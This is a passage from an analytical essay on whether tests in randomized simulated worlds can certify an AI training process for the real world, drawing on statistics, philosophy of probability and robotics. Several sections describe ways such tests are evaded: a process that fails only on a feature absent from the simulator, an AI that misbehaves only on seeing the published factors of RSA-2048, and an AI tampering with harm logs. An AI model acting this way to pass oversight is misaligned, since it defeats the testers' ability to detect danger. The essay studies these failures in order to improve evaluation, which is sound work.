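D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in studies that compare treated people with untreated ones (*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*). Researchers running these studies often assume that the ratio between the two groups' distributions stays within fixed limits. The paper shows that as the number of recorded features grows, this assumption forces the average difference between the groups towards zero, unless the features are strongly correlated. The assumption also limits how reliably anyone can tell the groups apart. If the groups are equally large and neither distribution ever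 exceeds ten times the other, no classifier can be right more than 10 times out of 11.

So a company whose engineers can tell simulated towns from real ones at a glance shouldn't assume that B is small. The exception is when the two distributions differ only in a few features and agree on everything else once those features are fixed, as in the example with snow.

Most of the 1,000 details have nothing to do with delivery robots, though. If the bakery's opening hours never affect whether a run fails, a difference in opening hours can't change the failure rate. If whether a run fails depends on only five of the details, we can calculate both bounds from those five alone. The total variation distance then falls to 0.18 and B to about 2.5, so a 1 percent failure rate over D guarantees a rate of at most about 2.5 percent over Q.

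Error scores can be compared instead of the full data because discarding information can't make two distributions differ more. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this fact in a proof about error scores, which can't differ more between two situations than the data used to compute them. The choice of distance can also determine whether there is any guarantee. In an example from *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), the correction for total variation grows to 2, which is useless for a probability, but a distance that compares only how often the scores fall below each value still supports a 90 percent guarantee.

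But nobody can pick out the five details without knowing how the process fails. The first company did not know that level crossings mattered, and if it had, it would have repaired the process.

The company also can't measure the total variation distance directly. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), this is impractical without formulas for both distributions, and Ben-David and colleagues say that samples can't give an accurate estimate in general. They replace it with a distance that considers only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers of a chosen kind could disagree. The company can estimate that distance by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, which requires no correct labels from the new domain.

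But the bound then includes the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that kind can achieve on the two domains, and measuring this error requires correct labels from the new domain. The method also needs many samples from Q. A robot company could get them by collecting descriptions of real towns, but when each sample describes a whole world, only one real sample exists.

### One fixed town and the probability of something like it

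The company can do without Q and without exchangeability if D produces towns like the real one often enough. Suppose that any failure in the real town would also occur in a set of similar towns, and that D gives this set probability p. This p is D's coverage of the real town. If the process would fail in the real town, each test then has at least a probability p of exposing the failure. The calculation for ruling out a failure rate then applies with p in place of epsilon, so the company needs

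n ≥ ln(1/delta) / p

The conclusion is now about the real town, which doesn't have to be random. A process that would fail there has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test.

For the fault at level crossings, p is one in 500, so the company needed about 1,500 clean towns instead of 300. If the fault appeared in only half of the towns with a crossing, the company would have needed about 3,000.

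The number of clean towns the company needs depends on p, which can be very small. Suppose the real town has 20 independent yes-or-no features, and a failure occurs only when all 20 have their real values. If the generator sets each feature by tossing a coin, p is 2^(−20), or about one in a million, and the company needs 3.1 million clean towns. If the generator gives each feature its real value with probability 0.9, p is 0.12, and about 25 clean towns are enough.

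Knowing about the real town therefore helps a great deal, and so does knowing about the failure. If only three of the 20 features have to match, choosing features by coin toss gives a coverage of one in eight, and 24 towns are enough.

The figure of 25 is also optimistic, because it holds only if the generator favours the real value of all 20 features. Designers who are right about nine features out of ten will, on average, be wrong about two of the 20. If the generator gives each of those two its real value with probability 0.1, p falls to 0.0015, and the company needs about 2,000 towns. The table shows how the number of clean towns needed depends on how strongly the generator favours the designers' guesses, for a delta of 5 percent and a failure that requires all 20 features.

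| Probability of each guessed value | All 20 guesses right | 2 guesses wrong | 5 guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 2,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.75 | 950 | 8,500 | 230,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 million | 3.1 million | 3.1 million |

The table gives some support to Kalai's preference for a broad range of simulations. If the generator follows the designers' guesses with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9, the company needs 925 more towns when every guess is right and over a million fewer when five are wrong. But a generator that ignores the guesses altogether is worse than the other two in every column.

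The weak point of this approach is that the company doesn't know p. To work it out, the company would have to know which features the failure depends on and what values they have in the real town. Similarity in the obvious features may not be enough. Suppose an engineer writes code that produces a bad controller only when it recognises the real town's exact street map. A simulated town with the same climate, traffic and crossings, but one street fewer, would never show the failure. How well D covers the real town therefore depends on the process under test.

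### A theorem for randomized simulators

A proved result in robotics involves the same probability. In domain randomization, researchers train a robot's control policy in a simulator whose settings, such as friction, they redraw at random, and then use the policy on a real robot. They hope the real world will be like one more variation of the simulator. In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) state the hypothesis behind the method as a requirement that the real world have a probability above zero under the randomization. Where settings vary continuously, the requirement applies to a region around the real world in which no policy's performance changes much. That region's probability is a form of coverage. The requirement alone isn't enough for a useful guarantee, because a probability of one in a million would meet it.

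Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, work out how much the size of the probability matters. They model the simulator as a class of possible worlds that share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in the probabilities of what follows each action. They assume that one of these worlds is the real one, though nobody knows which. They also assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance over the class, with every world equally likely. The policy has a memory, so it can use past experience to identify which world it is in. The sim-to-real gap is how much worse this policy performs in the real world than the best policy for that world.

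Their Lemma 1 covers a class of M worlds that includes the real one. Suppose some policy, even one that is impractical to find, has a shortfall of at most C in every world. The trained policy has the best average performance across these worlds, so its average shortfall is also at most C, and its M shortfalls add up to at most M × C. No shortfall is negative, so the one in the real world can't exceed that total. With 100 worlds and a C of 2 points, the trained policy falls short by at most 200 points in the real world. The bound is this loose because the policy may do perfectly in the other 99 worlds and have its whole shortfall in the real one.

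With infinitely many worlds, the exact real one usually has probability zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use a neighbourhood, which contains all the worlds within a certain distance of the real one. They assume that the trained policy's performance changes by at most L for each unit of distance there. The bound becomes

shortfall in reality ≤ C / (probability of the neighbourhood) + L × (radius of the neighbourhood)

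A larger neighbourhood has more probability, but its worlds resemble the real one less, so the second term grows.

Theorem 4 gives a value for C that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps the robot takes. If the run is 100 times as long, the bound on total loss is about ten times as large, so the bound on loss per step is about a tenth of what it was. Dividing by the neighbourhood's probability can cancel this benefit. If that probability is a thousand times smaller, the robot must run about a million times as long to get the same guarantee on loss per step.

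Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, there is a class of M worlds, and a real world among them, in which the shortfall is at least on the order of the square root of M times the number of steps. Some loss is therefore unavoidable. The bound from Lemma 1 grows faster with the number of worlds, as M to the power of 1.5, so this lower bound doesn't prove that one must divide by the full probability.

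The negative result is closer to the problem with D. A robot chooses between two actions at every step. The first always earns half a point. The second earns less than a quarter of a point in all worlds but one, where it earns a full point. If the robot takes 1,000 steps and there are 4,005 worlds, the policy with the highest average score never tries the second action, because a single attempt loses more points on average than the rare discovery would gain. If the real world is the one where the second action earns a full point, the robot earns 500 points instead of 1,000. This happens even though the simulator contains the real world exactly and training finds the best policy on average, because the simulator has no group of similar worlds that would make the second action worth trying.

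Two of the assumptions matter a lot for Kalai's proposal. Chen and colleagues require that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited average time, so it can recover from every mistake. They show that without this condition the shortfall can be almost the whole reward. In their example, the robot must choose once among many doors, only one of which leads to a reward, and can't come back. Many of the failures Kalai wants to test for, such as an AI taking control, are also irreversible. The other assumption is that the trained policy's performance changes smoothly near the real world. Checking this would require knowing how that policy behaves in worlds close to reality.

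The theorem also concerns one policy that a robot takes from simulation into reality, whereas Kalai's proposal trains a new AI in each environment, so the theorem doesn't directly prove anything about the proposal. But we divide by a probability for the same reason in both cases. A result averaged over D limits what can happen in a small part of D only after we divide by the probability of that part, and if that probability is zero, the result gives no limit.

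### One missing feature

It is easy to construct a process that passes every test and fails in reality. For example, someone could take a process that works in every town D can produce and add an instruction to produce a dangerous controller whenever the training data contains a feature that none of those towns has. The failure rate over D is exactly zero, so the process passes however many towns are tested. If the real town has the feature, the robots fail there.

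Such an instruction can be written by accident. Suppose the company's code finds examples of ambulances in the traffic recordings by labeling a vehicle as an ambulance when there is a siren on the soundtrack. In the generator, every ambulance on a call uses its siren, so the labels are always correct and the controllers learn to give way. But the real town bans sirens at night, so the code labels the silent ambulances as vans, and one night a robot blocks one for more than a minute.

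All the bounds fail in this case. The results are not exchangeable, because only the real town can fail. If Q describes towns with the ban, its total variation distance from D is 1, no finite B exists, and coverage is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a similar example for a single model. A cow detector trained and tested on pictures of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. They also warn that if developers let an AI generate the requirements for such tests, that AI may share blind spots with the system that learns from those requirements. The same can happen without an AI generator. Engineers who assume that ambulances use sirens will write this into both the simulator and the labelling code, so tests in the simulator will not reveal either mistake.

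No theorem about D alone can exclude such a case, because the construction works for every D that lacks some feature of the real town. Adding the missing feature is easy once someone has thought of it. If the generator bans night sirens in half of its towns, the fault will show up in about half of the tests. At worst, when a failure also depends on many other features, adding this one halves the coverage and doubles the number of towns the company needs. The company can't do this for every feature it might have overlooked, since 20 doublings multiply the number of towns by about a million.

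### Looking typical is not coverage

Kalai asks for a distribution from which the real world is a plausible sample. The example with 20 coin tosses shows how little this guarantees. The generator produces all 1,048,576 combinations equally often, so the real town is as plausible a sample as any other, whatever it is like. Yet the coverage for a failure that needs all 20 features is only about one in a million.

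A town can also look strange and still have good coverage. Suppose the real town has more dogs than all but one in 10,000 of the simulated towns. If dogs have nothing to do with the failures, the company can learn about the failures just as well from towns with fewer dogs.

Leibovich and colleagues tested whether a typical appearance helps predict how well a policy will work in the real world. They trained 60 policies to make a robot arm grasp and lift a small cube, using 20 different settings for randomizing the simulated images. To predict which policies would work best on the real arm without running them there, they measured how typical a set of real camera images looked compared with each policy's training images. This score was not enough by itself, because it could be inaccurate and depended heavily on the choice of method. The ranking improved when they multiplied the score by the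 policy's performance in simulated settings that it had not seen during training. They tested only one task, and only the images varied, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

Plausibility is still useful for rejecting generators. If the real town's traffic would be very unusual among the simulated towns, D gives little probability to traffic like that, and coverage is low for any failure that depends on it. But the check works only for features that someone thought to compare. For example, a comparison of streets, climate and traffic would not flag the town that bans sirens at night.

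## Can a distribution be justified without knowing the real one?

The company can't list every feature of the real town that might matter, so it must defend its D with an argument that doesn't require a complete description. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have offered several such arguments, and each relies on an assumption in place of the random draw that never happened.

### Exchangeability as an opinion

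The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability is one person's degree of expectation and that the world contains no probabilities. On this view, the claim that the 301 towns are exchangeable is an engineer's opinion rather than a fact. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* quotes a 1974 preface in which de Finetti defends this approach. Statisticians usually assume that repeated events are independent and equally probable. De Finetti thought it nearly impossible to define these notions for individual events if probability means frequency, and argued that exchangeability gives the same results without them.

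His argument rests on the theorem that exchangeable beliefs about an infinite sequence of yes-or-no results are equivalent to a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments (Poirier, 2010, *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*). An engineer who regards an endless series of towns as exchangeable must therefore reason as if every town failed independently at the same unknown rate, with some prior over that rate. If the prior is uniform, the chance of failure after 300 clean runs is 1 in 302, and this applies to the real town too as long as the engineer includes it in the series.

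Suppose an engineer learns before the test that exactly one of the 301 towns will fail. If the engineer considers the towns exchangeable, they must accept 300 to 1 as fair odds that the failing town is a simulated one. Most engineers would hesitate to accept those odds, because real towns contain things that nobody programmed. An engineer who thinks the real town is 30 times as likely to be the one that fails as any given simulated town puts its chance at 9 percent, so the bound of 1 in 301 doesn't apply to that engineer's beliefs.

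Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that the usual objections to de Finetti are largely unfounded. But even if de Finetti was right about probability, a safety guarantee has to convince people other than its author. De Finetti required opinions to be coherent, meaning that no set of bets would make their holder certain to lose. The company and the town council can both meet this requirement and still disagree about whether the real town belongs in the series. The company's judgement then gives the council no reason to let the robots in. Shared evidence often brings opinions closer together, but 300 simulated runs do this mostly for opinions about D.

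### One town, many classes

Judging exchangeability also requires choosing which towns to group the real town with. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the first company's generator, the process fails in 0.2 percent of all towns, and those are exactly the towns with a level crossing. The real town has a level crossing, so its failure rate is 0.2 percent if it is grouped with all towns and 100 percent if it is grouped with towns that have a crossing. Both rates are correct, and the company has to decide which one to act on.

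Hans Reichenbach, who discussed the problem in the 1940s, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But a narrower class usually contains fewer cases, which makes its statistics less reliable. If the company counts only simulated towns that match the real one on five yes-or-no features, each set by a coin toss, only about nine of its 300 towns remain. Nine clean runs rule out only failure rates above 28 percent. And if none of the five features is the level crossing, the narrower class is no more relevant than the wide one.

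Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the difficulty also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. A subjectivist can avoid it by allowing any coherent opinion, but then the theory is no guide to what to expect. A subjectivist who requires opinions to follow some body of evidence has to say which body. Hájek's answer is to treat probabilities as conditional from the start. There is then a probability of failure given that a town came from D, another given that it has a crossing, and no further question about which is the true one. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but the company still has to choose which condition to use when it decides whether to release the robots.

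The problem is easier to manage with many real towns. A company operating in thousands of them could compare predicted and observed failures in every class of town it can think of, and correct its predictions wherever the two differ. Its predictions would then be right on average in each class, though possibly wrong for any single town. Kalai's proposal concerns one world, so there is no such series of outcomes to compare with predictions.

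### Populations instead of distributions

A more radical response is that there is no real distribution for the company to find. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue this in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, and add that assuming a true data-generating distribution is especially misleading in social settings. They consider a lender that predicts defaults from many attributes. Suppose only three people among millions share a very favourable description, and two of them default. The "true" default rate for that description would be two thirds, but one more borrower could change it a lot, and no sensible lender would refuse a loan because of it. The rate also depends on whether the population covers ten years or twenty, and no fact about the world determines which is correct. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* makes the same case and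 adds that talk of such distributions does harm in social settings.

Höltgen and Williamson propose starting from a finite population and counting the samples one could take from it. Suppose a robot company lists the 1,000 real towns it hopes to serve, and the process would fail in ten of them. If the company picks 300 towns at random for supervised trials, only 2.8 percent of the possible selections miss all ten. The calculation uses the list and a fair way of choosing from it, not a distribution over towns. Höltgen and Williamson prove a more general result for classifiers, which limits the share of possible training sets on which a classifier's error differs much from its error on the rest of the population.

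The essay *statistics as algorithmic summarization* (2021) likewise recommends modelling the sampling rather than the population. Researchers can estimate the average height of humanity from a random sample without a theory of what determines height, because the randomness comes from how they choose the sample. By this standard, the first half of Kalai's guarantee is unusually secure, because D is a program that someone wrote and a random number generator really does draw from it. Most machine learning papers instead assume a distribution that nobody has seen. No such sampling procedure supports the step from D to the real world.

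A formula that Höltgen and Williamson take from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows how much the selection matters. For a population of N cases and a sample of l, the size of the difference between their average errors is exactly

correlation × √((N − l)/l) × standard deviation of the errors

where the correlation is between a case's error and whether it is in the sample. Suppose 1 percent of a million towns would fail. A correlation of only 0.0017 between failing and being left out is enough for a sample of 300 to contain no failures. Random selection typically produces correlations of about 0.001 in a population that size, which is why 300 clean towns are good but imperfect evidence. If a company picks towns for convenience, nothing keeps the correlation that small. In Kalai's proposal, the population would be all the simulated worlds plus the real one, and the real one has no chance of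 selection.

This position allows useful idealisations. Höltgen and Williamson accept data-generating distributions for stable settings such as gambling devices. A robot company might also treat next year's customers as draws from a stable market, a modelling decision it can defend with sales records.

### No free lunch

Suppose the company tries to stay neutral by treating every pattern of success and failure in the 301 towns as equally likely. After 300 clean runs, two patterns remain, one in which the real town succeeds and one in which it fails, so its chance of failure is still 50 percent. An even prior over failure rates gave 1 in 302. Both priors look neutral, but after the same test the first puts the chance of failure about 150 times higher. Both are also exchangeable, since the first treats the towns as independent fair coin tosses. Exchangeability alone therefore doesn't make a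 test informative about the next case.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, generalise this observation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will taste good. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule is always right in one history, always wrong in another, wrong once in three and wrong twice in the other three. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule does exactly as well on average as guessing. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so anyone who prefers one must show that it suits the real world.

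Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert never justified the uniform average. Using it amounts to assuming a world in which nothing can be learned, because past cases carry no information about future ones. Without the average, a weaker theorem remains. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This rules out a universal method but doesn't make all methods equal.

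They then point out that many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. The model is a set of candidate explanations or a prior, which the user supplies for each application. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to its model, because one can prove that it does about as well as the model allows. This is why statisticians prefer cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, to a rule that picks the worst. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) develops the same position but notes that no model has an absolute justification, because for any set of candidate explanations, there are situations in which the whole set is bad.

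In Kalai's proposal, D serves as the model. The calculation behind the 300 towns is valid for every D that anyone can sample from, which is a good reason to prefer it to, say, counting only the towns where nothing went wrong. But this validity gives no reason to prefer the first company's D to the railway company's. The mathematics can provide only a guarantee relative to D, and the no-free-lunch results explain why no cleverer calculation on the same 300 runs would provide more.

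Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer some help with choosing a model. They draw on philosophers who hold that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but that no single assumption lies behind all of them. The company can therefore defend narrow claims, such as that tyres grip wet asphalt in the simulator as they do on a test track, rather than the claim that its simulator resembles reality in general. Each narrow claim depends on others that also need justification, so the regress never ends. The philosopher Samir Okasha considers this less troubling than relying on one very broad assumption that nobody can test, though Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter. The practical benefit for the company is that its engineers can test narrow claims, although only the ones they have thought of making.

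### A prior over every computable world

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that requires no list of features. It weights each world by the chance that a general-purpose computer would produce it when fed a random program, with each bit chosen by a coin toss. If the shortest program that produces a world is K bits long, that world gets a weight of about 2^(−K). The resulting mixture gives simple worlds more weight, but it gives some weight to every world that a computer could simulate, including one where ambulances fall silent at night. The real world's coverage is therefore above zero, as long as the real world is computable.

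The bound that follows takes one line. If the process fails at a rate of at most epsilon over the mixture, and the real world makes up 2^(−K) of the mixture, then

failure rate in the real world ≤ 2^K × epsilon

Suppose K is 100. The factor is then about 1.3 × 10^30, so a failure rate of 1 percent over the mixture puts no limit on the failure rate in the real world. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that appears only in that world, testers need about 3.8 × 10^30 runs, which would take 120 trillion years at a billion runs per second. Yet 100 bits is only enough for about a dozen typed characters, and a town's street map alone takes far more.

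The fault may not depend on all 100 bits. If ten bits can specify its trigger, then worlds with the trigger might have a combined weight of about 2^(−10), and roughly 3,000 clean runs would be enough. But this assumes that the process can be tested in the other worlds drawn. Most short programs instead print a constant, repeat a pattern or never finish. The company could avoid wasting runs by drawing random modifications to its own simulator, so that K counts only the bits needed to turn the standard simulator into the real town. This is a sensible way to search for unforeseen faults, but the guarantee then depends on how far the standard simulator is from reality, which the company doesn't know.

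The same issue arises in the general theory as the choice of reference machine, the computer that runs the random programs. Switching to another general-purpose machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This hardly matters for prediction in the long run. The total error of Solomonoff's predictor grows roughly in proportion to K, because each observation of the real world helps eliminate wrong candidates. A tester who only simulates gets no such observations, so the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with K. A 50-bit translator can multiply that number by about 10^15.

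Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how badly the choice of reference machine can go wrong in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. For any computable policy, they construct a reference machine whose prior makes AIXI expect no further reward if it departs from that policy. As long as the policy keeps earning a reasonable reward, the agent follows it and never learns that this prediction is false. Someone could rig a test the same way by choosing a machine that gives short programs, and therefore high probability, to the worlds where a favoured process succeeds. Fixing a simple machine in advance is the natural remedy, but there is no agreed measure of simplicity that doesn't itself depend on a machine.

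No one can compute Solomonoff's mixture either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every prediction algorithm does badly on some computable sequence that another algorithm predicts perfectly. A predictor that does well in every computable world therefore can't be an algorithm. In practice, testers would have to limit each program's running time and memory, which would exclude some computable worlds.

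Our world is probably one of them. It contains the computer that runs the simulations, so a complete, full-speed simulation of it would have to contain a copy of that computer, running its own simulation, and so on. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this kind of problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. The objection is about running time and memory more than about K, since a short program can generate an enormous world. A defender can reply that the testers only need a smaller world in which the process would fail in the same way. But then the testers have to estimate coverage again, and they can no longer promise that no world is left out.

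### Training on draws from a simplicity prior

An online debate among AI safety researchers examined the idea in a related setting. Its proponent suggested training an AI to make safe predictions in purely synthetic environments, generated by short programs with limited resources or perhaps by neural networks with random weights. If the AI ran in each of n environments for as long as it would run in reality, the proponent argued, its chance of catastrophic failure would fall to the order of 1/n. This would take a great deal of computation, but the amount wouldn't grow exponentially. The AI also couldn't behave badly only in the real world, because the real world would be one more draw from the same prior that the AI couldn't distinguish from the others.

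A critic replied that any competitive system needs text from the internet, and that an AI could use such text to tell whether it is in training. It could work out the year, or check whether anyone had published the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a mathematical challenge. An AI that misbehaves only when it sees the correct factors will pass every test whose designers don't know them. The proponent answered that the training would use no real text, so the AI would know nothing about our world until its release. The critic then doubted that such training could produce anything useful, since successful neural networks exploit patterns particular to our world. The proponent replied that, if so, designers could build those patterns into the prior.

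They eventually traced much of their disagreement to realizability, by which they meant that one may treat the real environment as a draw from the prior, with bounds that weaken as the environment's prior probability falls. The critic doubted that this assumption would ever hold in practice.

The figure of 1/n and the factor of 2^K are both correct, but the first is an average over all the worlds the prior might have produced, while the second applies to one particular world. A process that fails only in a world with a K of 100 will almost certainly pass a billion tests and then fail in that world. The average is still tiny because that world has almost no weight in it. Someone who believes that our world is a typical draw from the prior can use the average. Building more of our world's patterns into the prior makes that belief more reasonable, but it also brings back the work of writing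 a good simulator.

### Updating on evidence from the real world

Because K is such a serious problem when testers observe nothing of reality, a natural step is to let them observe it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on the probability that an AI's next action causes harm under the true but unknown theory of the world. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, a correct member who foresees harm may be outvoted. If it follows its most worried member, the estimate is never too low, but one member with an eccentric theory can block every action. Bengio and colleagues look for a rule between the two that heeds worried members only if their theories remain plausible.

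Their first bound needs five assumptions. The set of theories is finite or countably infinite, it contains the true theory, the true theory has a prior probability above zero, no two theories are the same distribution, and the observations are independent draws from the true theory. The system multiplies each theory's posterior (its probability given the data so far) by the probability of harm that theory predicts for the proposed action, then picks the theory with the highest product. From some point on, the probability of harm predicted by the chosen theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't establish when that point comes, so a user can't tell whether it has passed.

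The second bound holds from the beginning and drops both independence and the requirement that theories differ. It uses a fact about the true theory's posterior, whose inverse doesn't increase on average as data come in. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000. The inverse then starts at 1,000, and the chance that it ever reaches 20,000 is at most 1 in 20. So with 95 percent probability, the posterior of the true theory never falls below 1 in 20,000. In general, with probability at least 1 − delta and at all times,

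true probability of harm ≤ (highest value of posterior × predicted harm) / (delta × prior of the true theory)

In the example, the division multiplies the estimate by 20,000. If a theory with a posterior of 1 percent predicts a 10 percent chance of harm, the bound is at least 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

A third bound avoids the division. The system ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction alpha of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If alpha is less than delta times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − delta the true theory is always among those kept, so the highest harm that any kept theory predicts is a valid bound. But someone has to choose alpha without knowing the true theory's prior. Under Solomonoff's prior with a K of 100 and a delta of 0.05, alpha would have to be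 below about 4 × 10^(−32), and almost any theory could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a single reward is too high. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines each arm's average reward, so there are 1,024 theories, and the true one is among them by construction. The agent plays up to 25 rounds, and a guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. With alpha close to zero, the third rule blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With alpha close to 1, the rule rarely blocked anything and usually underestimated the risk of arms with a 50 percent chance of exploding. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let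 the agent die often when the limit was 10 percent per action, because a 10 percent risk taken 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

These bounds concern the actions of a particular AI as it runs, whereas Kalai wants to test a training process beforehand. But the bounds show how real data can help in choosing a distribution. Observations replace the random draw, and a poor prior matters less as evidence accumulates. However, the true theory has to be in the set. If it is missing, Bengio and colleagues note, the posterior will give more weight to the theories closest to it as independent data accumulate. The closest theory overall can still be wrong about harm. If none of the company's theories includes a ban on night sirens, the posterior will give the most weight to whichever predicts ordinary traffic best, and that theory may badly underestimate how often a robot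 will block an ambulance. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to model everything correctly.

Data can't always distinguish between theories. One theory might describe when harm occurs and another when the records show that harm occurred. While the recording system works, both predict the same observations, so no amount of data favours the first. With a small enough alpha, the third rule keeps both theories. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the AI can then avoid even the first instance of tampering. A failure criterion in a simulator needs similar care, because it may depend on a log that the simulated AI can alter.

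### Guarding against the worst case in a set

The company could specify a set of distributions instead of defending one, and ask for the highest failure rate over the set. It wouldn't have to say how probable each distribution is, but the set would have to include the real one. In distributionally robust optimisation, the set usually contains every distribution within a chosen distance of D. One common distance is relative entropy, which is the average, over draws from the other distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the draw's probability under that distribution and its probability under D.

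If the failure rate over D is 1 percent, the worst rate within a distance of 0.1 is about 8 percent, and within a distance of 1 it is about 36 percent. Within 4.6, it is 100 percent, because the set then includes D restricted to the towns where the process fails. The two distributions with 1,000 details, each true half the time in one and 60 percent of the time in the other, are 20 apart. A set wide enough to allow for small errors in many irrelevant details therefore also includes a distribution over which the process always fails. To avoid this, the company has to restrict the set to changes in features it considers relevant, which requires the same judgement as before.

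A set of mixtures can be more useful. Suppose the company has a generator for each of five regions but doesn't know what share of its customers will come from each. If it tests about 460 towns per region and finds no failures, it can be 95 percent confident that all five regions have failure rates of at most 1 percent. Any mixture of the regions then has a failure rate of at most 1 percent too, because an average can't exceed its largest component. If the real distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of some mixture, the limit becomes 3 percent. This takes about 2,300 runs and removes one source of doubt, the regional shares. But mixing doesn't create new combinations, so if snow appears only in one region and ferries only in another, no mixture contains a town with both.

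The company could also consider individual worlds instead of distributions. With 20 yes-or-no features, it could test all 1,048,576 combinations once each, though each additional feature would double that number. If the features fully determine the result, these tests establish it with certainty for every combination, and they take about a third as many runs as the 3.1 million random draws needed for 95 percent confidence.

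A worst case can be too pessimistic to guide a choice, since in some towns every possible process may fail often. Suppose process A fails in 45 percent of runs in a blizzard town and 0.5 percent in an ordinary one, while B fails in 42 percent and 10 percent. B has the better worst case. But if the best achievable rates are 40 percent in a blizzard and zero otherwise, A is never more than 5 points from the best, while B can be 10 points away. Choosing the process with the smallest maximum gap is now known as minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951. It is a good way to choose between processes, and here it favours A, but it doesn't show that A is safe, because a process with little regret may still fail in almost half of its runs in a blizzard. It also requires an estimate of the best achievable result in every town.

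### Writing the world model down

Guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, makes the choice of worlds an explicit part of the design. Bengio and colleagues summarise the approach as having three components: a world model, which describes how the world behaves and may be a distribution over hypotheses; a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable states; and a verifier, which checks whether an AI's action or policy would violate the specification. It is not yet known whether anyone can build all three for a powerful AI.

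In Kalai's proposal, D corresponds to the world model, the failure criterion to the specification, and the count of failed runs to the verifier. The main difference is in the checking. A verifier that could prove a property for every town in the model would be certain to find the fault at level crossings, which 300 random towns can easily miss. But such a proof needs a description of the AI and the world that a mathematical procedure can handle, while sampling needs only a working simulator. Kalai's tests also cover the code that produces the AI, whereas a proof about one controller would have to be repeated for the next.

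A proof is no better than sampling at detecting a feature that the model omits, such as the ban on night sirens. But outsiders can at least criticise an explicit model. For example, an ambulance driver who reads in the list of traffic rules that every ambulance on a call sounds its siren may know of a town where that is false.

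## Have systems developed in randomized simulations worked in reality?

Robotics researchers can test whether an invented distribution has prepared a system for reality by running the system on a real robot and counting its failures. Many have done this with domain randomization, which trains a single neural network on many random variations of a simulator. Some of these networks worked on real robots without any real-world training, but most did worse than in simulation, and it was hard to predict how much worse from their simulated scores. These experiments are evidence about transfer rather than about Kalai's whole proposal, which would train a new AI in each environment.

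### Finding an object on a table

In an early success, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They made no attempt at realism. For every training image, they redrew:

- the number and shapes of other objects on the table
- the positions of all objects, and their surface patterns
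- the patterns on the table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number of lights, their positions and angles, and how shiny their reflections looked
- the amount and type of random noise in the image

A pattern could be a plain colour, a blend of two colours or a chequerboard. Other features stayed close to the real laboratory. The height of the table never changed, and the simulated camera stayed within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position.

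They then took 480 photographs of eight geometric objects, with part of the robot and some loose wires in view. On average, the networks located the objects to within about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Using two of the most accurate networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. In 9 of 10 trials with another network, it picked up a can of Spam from among food packages that had not appeared in training.

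If the 40 scenes are independent draws from scenes of that kind, two failures rule out a failure rate above about 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound depends only on the real trials, so it would be just as valid for a network developed another way. It is probably a little optimistic because the researchers chose the two networks for their accuracy.

Some kinds of randomization mattered much more than others. A network trained on images without other objects was off by an average of 7.2 cm on real photographs that contained them, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Leaving out the random noise made almost no difference.

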